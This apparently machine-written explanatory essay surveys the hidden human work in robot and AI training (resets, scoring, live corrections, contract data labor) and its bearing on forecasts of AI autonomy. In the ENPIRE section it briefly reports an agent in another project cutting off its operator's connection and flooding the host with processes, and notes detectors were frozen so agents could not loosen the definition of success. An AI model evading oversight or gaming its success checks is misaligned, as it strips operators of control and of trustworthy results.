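# Hidden human labor in AI training pipelines and what it means for forecasts of AI autonomy

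## The jobs people do in an AI training pipeline

An AI training pipeline is the series of steps by which a developer turns data, computing power and feedback into a working model. Computers carry out most of the steps, but people write and label examples, build practice environments, reset equipment, judge whether an attempt succeeded, restart training after a failure and test the finished model. Some of these people are researchers at AI companies. Many more are data workers on online platforms and at outside contractors, usually paid by the piece. Accounts of AI systems that learn or do research "by themselves" often omit this work, and forecasts of when AI will improve itself without human help may omit it too.

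The Robot Report's *UC Berkeley’s AI-powered robot learns Jenga whipping* (2025) describes a one-armed robot that could flick a single block out of a Jenga tower with a leather whip and leave the rest standing. According to the article, the robot learned from its mistakes and succeeded every time by the end of training. One researcher, Jianlan Luo, recalled having to "babysit the robot" for about the first 30% of training. The article also describes people giving demonstrations and making corrections with a special mouse, but it does not mention anyone putting the block back between attempts.

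*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the technical report behind the story, does record that job in a supplementary table. For the Jenga task, the table lists "Human reset" as the reset method and "Human annotation in the end of an episode" as the source of reward. After every swing, someone restored the tower and told the computer whether the swing had worked. The mouse corrections were for other tasks. The researchers judged live correction impractical for the whip, so they supplied 30 expert demonstrations beforehand.

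The same table allows a rough estimate of how the time was spent. The robot acted ten times a second, each attempt lasted 20 actions, and training used 10,000 actions. That makes about 500 attempts of two seconds each, or about 17 minutes of motion in a 75-minute session. The other 58 minutes come to about seven seconds per attempt. Luo and colleagues do not break that time down, but resetting and scoring presumably took much of it.

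One person could have done the human job in an afternoon, and the wages were small compared with the cost of a robotics laboratory. Yet the robot was idle for roughly three quarters of the session. Human hours, money and delay are separate quantities, so a job that takes few hours and little money can still account for most of the delay.

### The training loop and where people enter it

The Berkeley robot learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task repeatedly and is adjusted according to the results. Each attempt, called an episode, begins with the environment, the setting in which the system acts, in a known starting state, and ends in success, failure or a time limit. The system's actions come from a policy, which in this case is a neural network that turns camera images and the position of the arm into motor commands. A verifier, which may be a program, a model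 or a person, determines whether the episode succeeded. The training software then adjusts the network so that actions that led to success become more likely. Before the next episode, something or someone returns the environment to a starting state, which is called a reset. Language models go through the same cycle, with a mathematics question or a fresh copy of a software project as the starting state and a written answer or a set of edits as the attempt.

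People start work before the first training episode by supplying data. For most of their tasks, Luo and colleagues steered the robot by hand through 20 to 30 successful attempts to give the network examples to learn from. They also set up the environment by choosing and placing the cameras, cropping the images to the relevant part of the scene, and tuning the arm's controller so that random early movements would break nothing. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which AI coding agents run robot experiments after similar groundwork. The agents can start only once the environment has safety limits, an automatic verifier and an automatic reset, which the agents write while people assess the results.

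The next job is resets, which a learning robot cannot simply skip. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab observed that policies got substantially worse as resets became rarer, because the robot stayed near states that already earned it reward and visited too few others.

Luo and colleagues mostly handed scoring to software. For a typical task, they steered the arm through about ten attempts and clicked a button at the moments of success, which gave them about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. They used these images to train a classifier, a small network that sorts images into those two groups. It usually matched the human labels more than 95% of the time, and from then on it scored every episode. The Jenga task had no such classifier, so a person had to judge each swing.

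A person may also take over the controls while the loop is running, which is called an intervention. Luo and colleagues intervened often at first and less as the robot improved, until it needed no corrections. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two jobs that divide this work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A Teleoperator takes over robots remotely when they get into trouble, and a Floor Operator watches the fleet, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes. Together they supervise twelve robots. Zhai and colleagues treat human labor as "a central bottleneck" in adapting robot models to new tasks, and they measure success as improvement per unit of human labor and time.

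Large training runs on computing clusters also need operations staff to watch for faults and restart failed runs. Evaluation after training involves no learning, but each test attempt still needs a starting state and a score. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a project that tests robot policies on a bank of cheap arms, resetting the scene is the main manual step, and people also do some of the scoring.

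### Setup labor and recurring labor

Some of these jobs happen once per task or system, and everyone afterwards reuses the result. That is setup labor. Others come round again with each episode, batch of data, failure or new model, and those are recurring labor. The difference matters because training involves so much repetition. If setup takes S hours, each episode needs r hours of human attention, and there are N episodes, then the human time per episode is

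S/N + r.

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero while the second stays constant. Ten hours of setup spread over 10,000 episodes comes to 3.6 seconds per episode. A 30-second manual reset still adds 30 seconds per episode, or more than 83 hours in total.

If the ten hours of setup had gone into a device that did the resetting, it would have taken 1,200 episodes to save that much time. The Jenga robot made only about 500 attempts, with perhaps seven seconds of other work after each, so resetting by hand was the sensible choice. This is part of the reason manual work survives in short experiments, and its presence there is weak evidence that nobody could automate it. The classifiers, by contrast, were worth setting up. Inserting a memory card into a motherboard took Luo and colleagues at least 320 training episodes, and about five minutes of labeling spread over those episodes is less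 than a second each.

*ENPIRE* relies on the same arithmetic, treating human effort in building the environment as "a one-time cost" that later robots and runs share. That holds as long as the environment stays useful. A classifier that recognizes a seated memory card is no help with a car dashboard, and Luo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task that used one. Human work can also recur with each round of training. Zhai and colleagues' robots go through several rounds, and every round needs people to study the latest failures, intervene, reset scenes and collect or sort new data. Work that looks like setup within one project can be recurring labor for a company that adds a task every week.

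*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly that systems trained on past data adapt poorly to new situations, so the more tasks people try to automate with AI, the more human-generated data it needs. This may well be true of total labor, but labor per episode or per task could still fall steeply, as it did with the robot classifiers. Forecasters need to know which of the two quantities a claim refers to.

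### Three ways for labor to be hidden

Published methods can leave out human labor. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the operator on whom Luo's system depends. Their software compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration, nudges the arm back when it strays, and replays part of the recording when it gets stuck. On five of six tasks, the robot reached a perfect score in no more training time than with a human making the corrections. This saves labor, and Liu and colleagues describe the result as doing without "a human in the loop". But they mention "manually annotated binary sparse rewards" in one sentence of their experimental setup, which most likely means that a person marked attempts as successes or failures. They also do not explain who or what handled the resets. The robot works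 with a hand-held object in all six tasks, so it may have managed most resets alone, but in the drawer-opening task someone or something had to close the drawer between attempts.

Such omissions can be unintentional. When a Google team taught a four-legged robot to walk in the real world, a person had to step in hundreds of times. "Initially I didn't think about that," the team's leader, Jie Tan, told MIT Technology Review in 2020. By then, the group had turned to automating the job.

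Other labor is hidden because contractors do it, and they are not in the headcount of the company that trains the model. *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri, gave a name to the undervalued human labor, bought in small on-demand tasks, that keeps seemingly automatic websites and apps running. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, covers the AI industry's share of this labor. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville, distinguished three roles among the workers. Trainers produce and label data, verifiers check a system's output, and imitators do the work that customers believe a machine is doing.

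Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, cite research by Casilli and two colleagues on workers in Madagascar who imitated AI by watching the video feeds of supposedly AI-powered security cameras day and night. Williams and Miceli also point out that "collecting" data often means commissioning it from workers, who record their voices or photograph rooms in their homes. They also cite a survey that found no evidence of AI in 40% of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI-focused, but this is less convincing because those companies may have been running ordinary software rather than secretly using people to do the work.

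*Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on fieldwork that began in 2017, reports that data workers' contribution is invisible to the public and "sometimes even to industry actors". Rahman and Sultana (2025) came to a similar view in *Ghostcrafting AI* after eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh, whose part in building AI went largely unrecognized. This literature establishes that the labor is widespread and that people close to the industry can overlook it. However, it focuses on working conditions and recognition, and offers little on how many hours of labor a given model requires or whether developers ever have to wait for the work to be done.

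Finally, a forecaster's list of tasks may leave out some of the labor. An autonomy forecast predicts when AI will be able to do certain work without people. The most consequential of these forecasts concern AI research, because AI that does the research could build better AI, which would do the research even faster. This feedback loop is known as an intelligence explosion. Such forecasts depend on an idea of what the research consists of, so Owen (2024) interviewed researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. The researchers expected AI to take over engineering tasks, especially coding, more readily than the generation of ideas. But researchers describing their own work are unlikely to mention the people who grade answers for a supplier or replace failed parts in a data center.

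### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a more systematic inventory two years later in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by the tasks they involve, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. Its entry for computer and information research scientists is far too coarse for tracking AI research, because the first task listed amounts to solving problems that involve hardware and software.

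Denain and his co-authors wanted a finer list because people usually forecast AI by extending trends in things that are easy to measure. Two examples are the computing power used in training and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Neither directly measures how close AI is to doing AI research. A model may be able to fine-tune a small network on request but still be unable to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. Epoch AI calls extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

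The list contains over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle, each with its own inputs and outputs. The fourth category, "Run", takes in a benchmark or experiment with its supporting software and produces a set of results. Its three parts are monitoring runs, keeping the computing hardware working, and keeping models available to users. The authors split a task in two wherever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, then rated how far current AI automates each task.

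| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All of the task |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The task, much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
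| 5 | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from 4 to 5 matters because at a company where every task stood at 4, AI would do most of the work, but a person would still supervise and approve each piece of it.

The authors call the list a first attempt and the ratings "quite subjective". They compiled it from earlier literature and brainstorming, and they ask readers to report tasks they missed. They also doubt that AI systems would need to do every task humans do now. For example, AI systems might not need a memo that summarizes results if they can share findings in some other way. Future AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research.

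A list with Epoch AI's scope, "a frontier AI company's research workflow", would clearly include the staff who watch training runs and look after hardware, though such support work is easy to forget when one pictures a researcher having ideas. Contract labor is a less clear fit. The company may see buying ten thousand graded answers as a single task of ordering and checking data, while the supplier's workers spend months producing them. AI could take over the ordering completely without changing how the grading is done. Resetting robots is even less central to a list built around companies that mostly train language models.

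Counting tasks raises a separate problem, since some take far more time than others. If AI fully automates 57 of 60 tasks and the remaining three take up 30% of all the human hours, then AI has automated 95% of the tasks but only 70% of the hours. The automation fraction is based on hours: it is the share of research work, measured in the human time it would take, that AI does without people. Epoch AI proposes tracking the share of tasks automated over time, which would be informative, but anyone using it to measure labor would need to weight the tasks by time.

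Measures of self-improvement can also exclude human help by design. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts robot systems into four levels of evidence. The top level requires proof that a system has revised its own training process and that the revision improves learning. Human involvement is recorded separately, which is sensible because a system can improve its own training while people assist it. But a robot could then reach the top level with someone resetting the scene after every attempt, so forecasters should not treat the level as a measure of independence from people.

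These jobs could affect a forecast in either direction. A task that still needs a person limits the speed of everything that has to wait for it, even if all the other steps get faster, as Amdahl's law describes in computer engineering. A forecast that left out such a task would expect progress to accelerate too early or too sharply. But a large amount of human labor doesn't necessarily slow research down, because contractors can write training problems months in advance and a company can hire a thousand of them to work at once. The number of people doing a job is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the pace of research without also knowing whether the next step can begin before they finish.

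## Resetting and supervising robots between trials

A robot in training usually has to wait for a person before it can continue. If it is learning to close a door, it can try again only after someone reopens the door, and that work can't be done in advance. Someone also has to be available while the robot practices to correct it during attempts and judge the results. The number of hours a robot practices each day can therefore depend on how long people are available to do this work.

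### Why standard methods treat resets as free

Reinforcement learning textbooks describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r, and a distribution ρ of starting states. The aim is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible from a start drawn from ρ. Training draws a new start thousands or millions of times, and the theory ignores the work of resetting the task each time. This is reasonable in simulation, where the program can save the whole simulated world to memory and restore it exactly. With a physical robot, someone has to put objects such as a mug back in place between trials.

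Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the problem down without free resets. The world supplies one starting state, once. After that the learner gets a single unbroken stream of experience, and at each step t the algorithm produces an action and a policy π_t, its best guess so far. Let J(π) be the reward that π would earn, on average, if it began from a proper start. The algorithm should keep this sum small:

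Σ_t [J(π\*) − J(π_t)],

where π\* is the best possible policy. An algorithm does well by finding a good policy early in the stream. A second version of the problem is for robots that keep learning on the job. It has no separate test and counts the average reward over the robot's lifetime, so a cleaning robot does well if the floor has been clean.

Real laboratories allow some help, which Sharma and colleagues model as a small probability ε, at every step, that someone restores a starting state:

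next state ~ (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·).

If a person resets the robot with probability ε at each step, the expected gap between resets is 1/ε steps. Ordinary training has a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so ε lies between 0.001 and 0.01. The paper describes a reset every few hours to few days as reasonable to arrange, which means a gap of 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. The Stanford AI Lab saw the decline from rarer resets at gaps of up to 100,000 steps, the bottom of that range.

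### Ways to automate a reset

The simplest remedy is to build the reset into the apparatus. A spring can shut a drawer, and a raised edge can keep a ball on the table. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoEval* that most attempts to automate robot testing had relied on springs or scripts made for one task. Making these takes setup labor, so they save work only over a long run of the same task.

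A scripted or model-based reset puts the same effort into software. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) used one to teach a 1/10-scale car to drive fast on slippery indoor tracks. Walls of flexible duct hose kept the car on the course. When the car hit a wall, a hand-designed controller backed it away at no more than one meter per second, then returned control to the learning policy. The only manual work was placing the car on the course and swapping its batteries. The car trained for 900 episodes on a 13-meter loop and another 600 on a 40-meter one. An episode ended when the car had recovered from a collision or taken 500 steps (25 seconds). After training, the car averaged 2.0 meters per second on the shorter loop, compared with 1.4 for a car trained with the usual learning rule and 0.4 for a controller that did not learn. Each version was trained only once on the real track, so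 luck may explain some of the gap, but ReBound's learning rule also did better on three simulated courses with five training runs each.

The usual rule did worse partly because it was designed for training in which people do the resetting. It treats a collision as the end of the episode and counts no reward after it, although this car was soon driving again. If a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one, a collision followed by a recovery of τ steps should preserve a share γ^τ of the later value. Honda and colleagues set γ to 0.99, and on one simulated course the average recovery took 38 steps, or about two seconds. Since 0.99^38 is about 0.68, a crash should have reduced the value of future driving by about a third, on top of the explicit penalty for hitting the wall, but the usual rule deducted all of it. The error grows as resets get faster, so automating the resets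 also meant changing the learning algorithm.

The car's controller works because backing away from a wall is easy to model. Rearranging objects is harder, although the coding agents in *ENPIRE* have written a routine that pulls a graphics card back out of its slot. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a choice between code written in advance, which takes little compute to run, and a general model, which plans each reset from the current scene and can handle states that nobody foresaw. Either way, something has to check the result, because if a reset fails unnoticed, the next attempt begins from the wrong state and enters the training data under the wrong label.

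When nobody can program a reset, a robot may be able to learn one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy to do the task together with a reset policy to undo it. They also estimated how well the reset policy would do from each state, and aborted the forward attempt when it was about to enter a state from which the reset policy could not return. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained the second policy to produce a sequence of starting states, beginning with easy ones.

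A later Stanford method, MEDAL, trains the backward policy to reach any of the states that an expert passed through while demonstrating the task, rather than to restore the original starting state. These states are easier to reach, and some are close to the goal, so the forward policy can practice the end of the task before the whole task. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's states from those the backward policy visits, and the backward policy earns reward by reaching states that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's.

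The Stanford AI Lab team then built MEDAL++, which works from camera images and learns its own reward, using the last moments of the demonstrations as examples of success. For each of four tasks, the researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of doing the task and 50 of undoing it, and let a robot arm practice for 30 hours. They then tested the trained policy against one that only imitated the demonstrations of doing the task, giving each 50 attempts.

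| Task | Imitation only | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, unfamiliar starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a peg | 4% | 52% |

The researchers summarize the gains as 30% to 70%, meaning percentage points. The table leaves out the human work. People reset the scene during the first half hour to give the robot varied data. After that they reset it about once an hour, though they sometimes left the robot alone for several hours. (The lab's blog post gives different totals, about 20 hours and fewer than 50 interventions.) The robot collected about 300,000 steps, so it needed a person roughly every 10,000 steps. That gap between interventions is ten times the longest in ordinary training, but a tenth of the shortest that Sharma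 and colleagues hoped for.

The main cause of delay was the software, not people. The arm could act ten times a second but acted only about 3.5 times a second because the software alternated between acting and learning. At full speed, the same 300,000 steps would have taken a little over eight hours.

A robot doesn't need a separate policy for undoing its work if one useful task ends where another begins. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) cites a 2021 project that trained a robot hand this way for more than 60 hours without a human reset. The paper's own experiment was much smaller, but it recorded what every attempt required. A home-built arm used one policy to move a cube from a marked square to a tray and another to bring it back, with neither policy learning at the time. Over five sessions with 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded on 58 of 79 valid attempts, and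 people stepped in 11 times, sometimes just to place the cube at the start of a session. The published averages imply about five minutes of human work in total, but people were needed every four or five minutes on average, so someone had to stay nearby.

The record also shows overhead that a count of resets would miss. The robot spent about a quarter of its time returning the arm to its home position and waiting for the camera software to find the cube. The return home was a late addition, made after the placing policy failed five times out of five because each attempt started wherever the previous one had ended. Asking for help after two failures in a row made little difference, since placing attempts right after a failure succeeded 62% of the time, about the same as the overall 60%. With so few sessions these comparisons are weak, and an arm with more predictable faults might benefit from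 such a rule. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) goes further and has vision-language models run the whole practice loop.

All these systems still require preparation by people. Han and colleagues point out that a robot can need fewer manual resets and still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections.

### Dropped and broken objects

A backward policy can return a cube from the tray but not from the floor. Suppose each trial has a probability q of ending in a state that the robot cannot undo. The chance that it is still practicing after n trials is

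(1 − q)^n,

which shrinks toward zero for any fixed q, however small. At q = 1%, the robot has a 37% chance of lasting 100 trials and less than a 1% chance of lasting 480. Only a robot that learns to avoid the mistake altogether can go on indefinitely.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give a version of this formula in which the risk can change from step to step, and tested it in simulation. In one task, an arm pushed an object toward targets that the researchers moved progressively closer to the edge of a table. For policies trained without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. For policies trained with regular resets, it stayed at zero. The researchers then put a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended with one out of reach. This is good evidence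 that irreversibility caused the failures, and it is also a reason to use simple rigs like the shelf.

A shelf does not help with a torn cloth, an overbent wire or a burnt-out motor, so the researchers also tried prevention, using software that estimates the probability that the robot can still get back to a starting state and takes over when the estimate falls too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, this cut the share of runs that ended stuck from 63% to zero. With a much larger trap, the share fell only from 89% to 88%. On the tabletop, the software predicted falls very accurately but could not prevent them, because the object was already sliding and the arm could not reach around to block it. Even a version with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable lost the object in 95% of runs at the hardest setting tested. In such cases, the prediction is useful mainly for calling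 a person early.

*Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025), a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, presents RSA, a method that helps a robot recognize irreversible states. Earlier methods relied on knowledge of the particular task, such as a rule that anything below table height is lost. RSA instead represents a state by how the agent behaves in it. A mug on the floor and a block behind a cabinet look different, but in both cases the arm can no longer move the object. The method is presumably general because it relies on shared patterns like this. RSA also chooses practice states that are neither trivial nor too hard for the agent's current ability.

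Lee reports better performance than existing methods with fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments. Shaik and Venkataraman object that detectors like RSA's have not been calibrated against known answers at different levels of failure severity, but they do not list RSA among the methods they tested. A detector cannot fetch the mug, but it can reduce how often a person has to visit the robot, which may be enough for many purposes. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (2023) aimed to reduce resets rather than eliminate them, and on a simulated search task its method outperformed ordinary training with 99.97% fewer resets.

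### Correcting the robot during training

Luo and colleagues' method, HIL-SERL, relies on live corrections from a skilled operator, who has to watch continuously to know when to act. The corrections tapered off on the Berkeley tasks, but they can remain frequent on others. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests HIL-SERL on five tasks and reports an average human intervention rate of 54%, from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel.

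AutoSERL, the single-demonstration system from Liu and colleagues, uses fixed rules to decide when to steer the arm and when to replay the recording. It starts steering when the arm is two centimeters from the recorded path, and it never steers the arm back to a point it has already passed. It replays the recording when the arm is near the object and has made almost no progress for 20 steps. Once the robot succeeds in an episode with fewer than ten of these automatic corrections, the system permanently turns them off.

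After eight minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts at inserting a plug. The same learning method, given 20 demonstrations instead of one but no corrections, succeeded in none. With steering but no replay, the robot did worse than with no help at all, because the steering could lead it to places where it got stuck. When the corrections never switched off, the drawer-opening policy improved for a while and then declined. In one case, the robot improved on its demonstration, learning to insert the plug in 54 steps instead of 99.

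Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recorded path is a poor guide when a task can go wrong in many ways. Lin and colleagues' comparison supports this. When they ran AutoSERL on their five tasks, people intervened at an average rate of 14%. The rate was close to zero for inserting a tube and 34% for folding a towel. AutoSERL's average success rate was 74%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL.

Lin and colleagues' own system, UniIntervene++, learns when to help. At each decision point, it chooses among the robot's current policy, a correction toward a demonstrated path, and a program assembled from basic movements such as gripping and holding. Effective help could keep the policy from ever practicing alone, so the system regularly schedules periods without help and lengthens them as the robot succeeds. The system reached 90% success with a human intervention rate of 0.8%. Lin and colleagues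 ran these tests themselves on one robot arm, including the tests of competing systems.

An intervention rate is also a poor measure of supervision time. UniIntervene++ keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, and a person can stand ready for an hour without intervening or raising the rate. Saving that hour requires a robot that is safe to leave alone or a supervisor who can watch many robots at once.

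### Scoring the attempts

Even a simple verifier can take a lot of work to get right. Telrandhe and Sharma's camera software had to tell whether a cube was in a tray, and it needed three corrections to become reliable. The camera angle made a cube inside the tray appear to be outside, a cube carried over the tray appeared to be inside, and the arm blocked the view as it released the cube.

General-purpose robot policies take more work to test because each must be run many times on many tasks. Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation of one such policy, OpenVLA, and its competitors that took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human labor, or roughly 2.4 minutes per attempt. Their system, AutoEval, automates the whole testing cycle for a fixed scene. They build a success classifier by collecting about 1,000 images in under ten minutes and fine-tuning a model on them to determine,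 for example, whether a drawer is open. They train a reset policy on about 100 demonstrations of restoring the scene, which take less than two hours to record. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked and triggers a second try if it did not. The software also restarts failed motors, and it messages an on-call operator if repeated attempts fail.

AutoEval ran about 500 attempts in 24 hours with three human interventions, and its results closely matched those of human evaluators. Preparing a new task takes one to three hours of human effort, the same time as 25 to 75 manual attempts at 2.4 minutes each, so automating makes sense even for a fairly short study.

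The largest recent evaluations nevertheless depend on people. Evaluators in *RoboArena* (2025) chose their own tasks and surroundings, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. They completed just over 600 comparisons of seven policies. A successor, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reached 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. Its organizers considered relying on students and volunteers too hard to sustain, so they hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the trials, reset the scenes and assess the results.

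Humans still do the scoring here partly because the evaluation is meant to cover varied tasks and settings. Setting up an AutoEval station is worth the time when one task is repeated in one place, but RoboColosseum's main track keeps changing the task and the location. People can also give partial credit. None of the policies that Nguyen and colleagues tested on a humanoid robot completed any of its five tasks, so a yes-or-no classifier would have scored them all zero. Judged on progress toward the goal, they averaged between 13% and 23%. The organizers reduced the labor without automating it by choosing the most informative pairings. They reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, instead of about 1,000 with random pairings.

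### How many trials fit in a day

An automatic reset can be worthwhile even if it is slower than a person, because the robot can run for more hours a day. Suppose, using invented figures, that an episode lasts 30 seconds and a person needs another 30 to reset the scene. The robot completes 480 trials in an eight-hour day. An automatic reset that takes 45 seconds makes each cycle a quarter longer, but a robot running for 22 hours completes 1,056 trials. With the automatic reset, the robot exceeds 480 trials once it runs for more than ten hours a day.

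AutoEval may be a real case of this. Its 500 attempts a day average one every 2.9 minutes over 24 hours. The manual OpenVLA evaluation was slightly faster, at 2.4 minutes per attempt, though the robots and tasks differed. At that rate, a person working eight hours would complete about 200 attempts.

The advantage depends on what happens when the robot gets stuck. In the illustration, suppose people are present for the first eight hours, during which the robot completes 384 trials, and that they free it immediately whenever it jams. For the other 14 hours it runs alone, with time for 672 more trials, but a jam stops it until morning. If each trial has a probability q of causing a jam, the expected number of trials overnight is

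(1 − (1 − q)^672) / q.

| Chance of a jam per trial | Expected trials in 22 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1,056 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 870 |
| 3 in 500 | about 550 |
| 1 in 100 | about 480 |

If a robot jams once per hundred trials, running it day and night completes no more trials than running it for eight hours with a person beside it. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm needed help more often than that. AutoEval called for a person about three times in 500 trials. At that rate, leaving the robot unattended overnight loses about 500 trials, roughly half of the day's potential. Someone on call could recover most of them with about four visits a night, which might take only minutes.

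## Coding agents that run robot experiments

Springs, reset policies and success classifiers save labor, but an engineer usually has to prepare them for each task. *ENPIRE*, a project published in June 2026 by NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, uses coding agents for much of that engineering. These agents are language models set up to write, run and revise programs. They first write code that resets the task and scores each attempt. They then run the research themselves, testing training methods on real robots until the robots succeed reliably.

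The researchers built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, three or four cameras and a computer with one graphics card. They tested three agents: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6). The four main tasks were sliding a T-shaped block into a target position (Push-T), inserting pins into four-millimeter holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

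### Building the environment with human feedback

In the first stage, people and agents prepare a task to run unattended. Safety limits restrict where and how the arms can move, and an attempt that crosses a limit counts as a failure and triggers a reset. The grippers also close with limited force, so a misaligned pin makes the arm stall instead of breaking something.

The agents write each reset by combining existing tools for vision, planning and control. For the graphics card, the program works like this:

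1. Find the motherboard, slot and card in the camera images with SAM 3, a model that outlines objects named in ordinary words, and estimate the card's position in three dimensions.
2. Grip the card and check the torque on the gripper, which indicates whether the fingers are holding anything and whether it is slipping.
3. Pull the card out of its slot.
4. Plan a path that avoids collisions, pass the card between the arms and park it for the next attempt.
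5. If a check fails along the way, try again.

A reset can also skip the easy part of a task. In pin insertion, the reset code picks up a pin and holds it over the hole, and the episode starts there. This concentrates practice on the hardest movement, but the policy learns only that movement. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reset that restores only convenient states leaves out the states where a program most needs testing. The graphics-card reset partly avoids this problem by varying the starting positions more widely than earlier work did.

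To score attempts, the agents write a success detector for each task. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and set targets for the detector's accuracy and speed. To test the detector for fastened zip ties, the researchers set aside labeled images that the agent could not train on or regrade. The agent tried different prompts for SAM 3, adjusted how it cropped the images, and settled on a geometric rule that the strap must pass through the head of the tie in both camera views. It then sped up the code until each check took less than 150 milliseconds. However, the agent could study its mistakes on the test images, so the detector's score on them may overstate how well it handles new attempts.

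The pin detector, which has little in common with this one, combines the camera view with the gripper's height and the force on it. Such narrow detectors make sense because general ones are still unreliable. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested how well 13 detectors based on vision-language models could judge whether robots had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

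People assess the resets and detectors, and the agents revise them. The researchers then freeze the code so that an agent cannot later raise its success rate by loosening the definition of success.

### Improving the policy without feedback

In the second stage, each agent receives a description of the task, training code that it may edit, and an instruction to reach 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes. It reads papers, changes the code, runs the robot, studies the recordings and tries something else. Nobody approves its commands, and it has unrestricted internet access. This requires less human attention, but safety depends on the sandbox around the agent and the limits on the robot. Li and colleagues mention another project, on simulated robots, in which an agent cut off the operator's connection and flooded the host computer with processes.

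The *ENPIRE* project page charts about three hours of work on pin insertion, with ideas numbered up to 86. A few ideas account for most of the progress. The most useful one, keeping the policy close to demonstrated behavior, raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while later adjustments added around one point each. One version of the chart also marks a 12.5-point gain labeled "Re-evaluate". If that means retesting an existing policy, chance variation between tests could matter as much as the best idea.

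The trained policies reached 99% success, but the researchers count a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent and each succeeded with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)^8 = 0.99

would give p ≈ 0.44. A robot that fails more often than not on a single try could therefore score 99%. Real tries are not independent, because the policy can respond to what went wrong, so the single-try rate could be higher or lower than this. Counting recoveries is reasonable for a robot that will have time to try again, but the result is hard to compare with success rates that allow only one try.

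The agents had much more trouble with real robots than with simulated ones. In Push-T, they wrote control programs instead of training a network, and all three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. The researchers blame variation in friction, contact and robot behavior between trials, which makes it harder to tell whether a change has helped. For the later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with trained networks, so people were still giving the research some direction, even if they did not intervene during a run.

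On pin insertion, the agents reached 100% success faster than a leading human-in-the-loop method. The researchers had already built that method's pipeline into the training code, so the comparison is evidence that agents can improve a strong method without live human help, not that they can invent one from scratch.

The "self-improvement" in the paper's title refers to the robot's policy. The language models behind the agents stay the same. Li and colleagues cite an October 2026 survey that found no independently verified case of recursive self-improvement in the robot research it covered.

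### Returns from a larger fleet

The researchers also ran several stations at once, with one agent per robot. The agents tested different ideas and shared code through Git, a version-control system, so each could copy changes that had worked for the others. Going from one robot to eight cut the time to a full score on Push-T from about five hours to two. The time to near-perfect pin insertion fell from more than 90 minutes to about 40.

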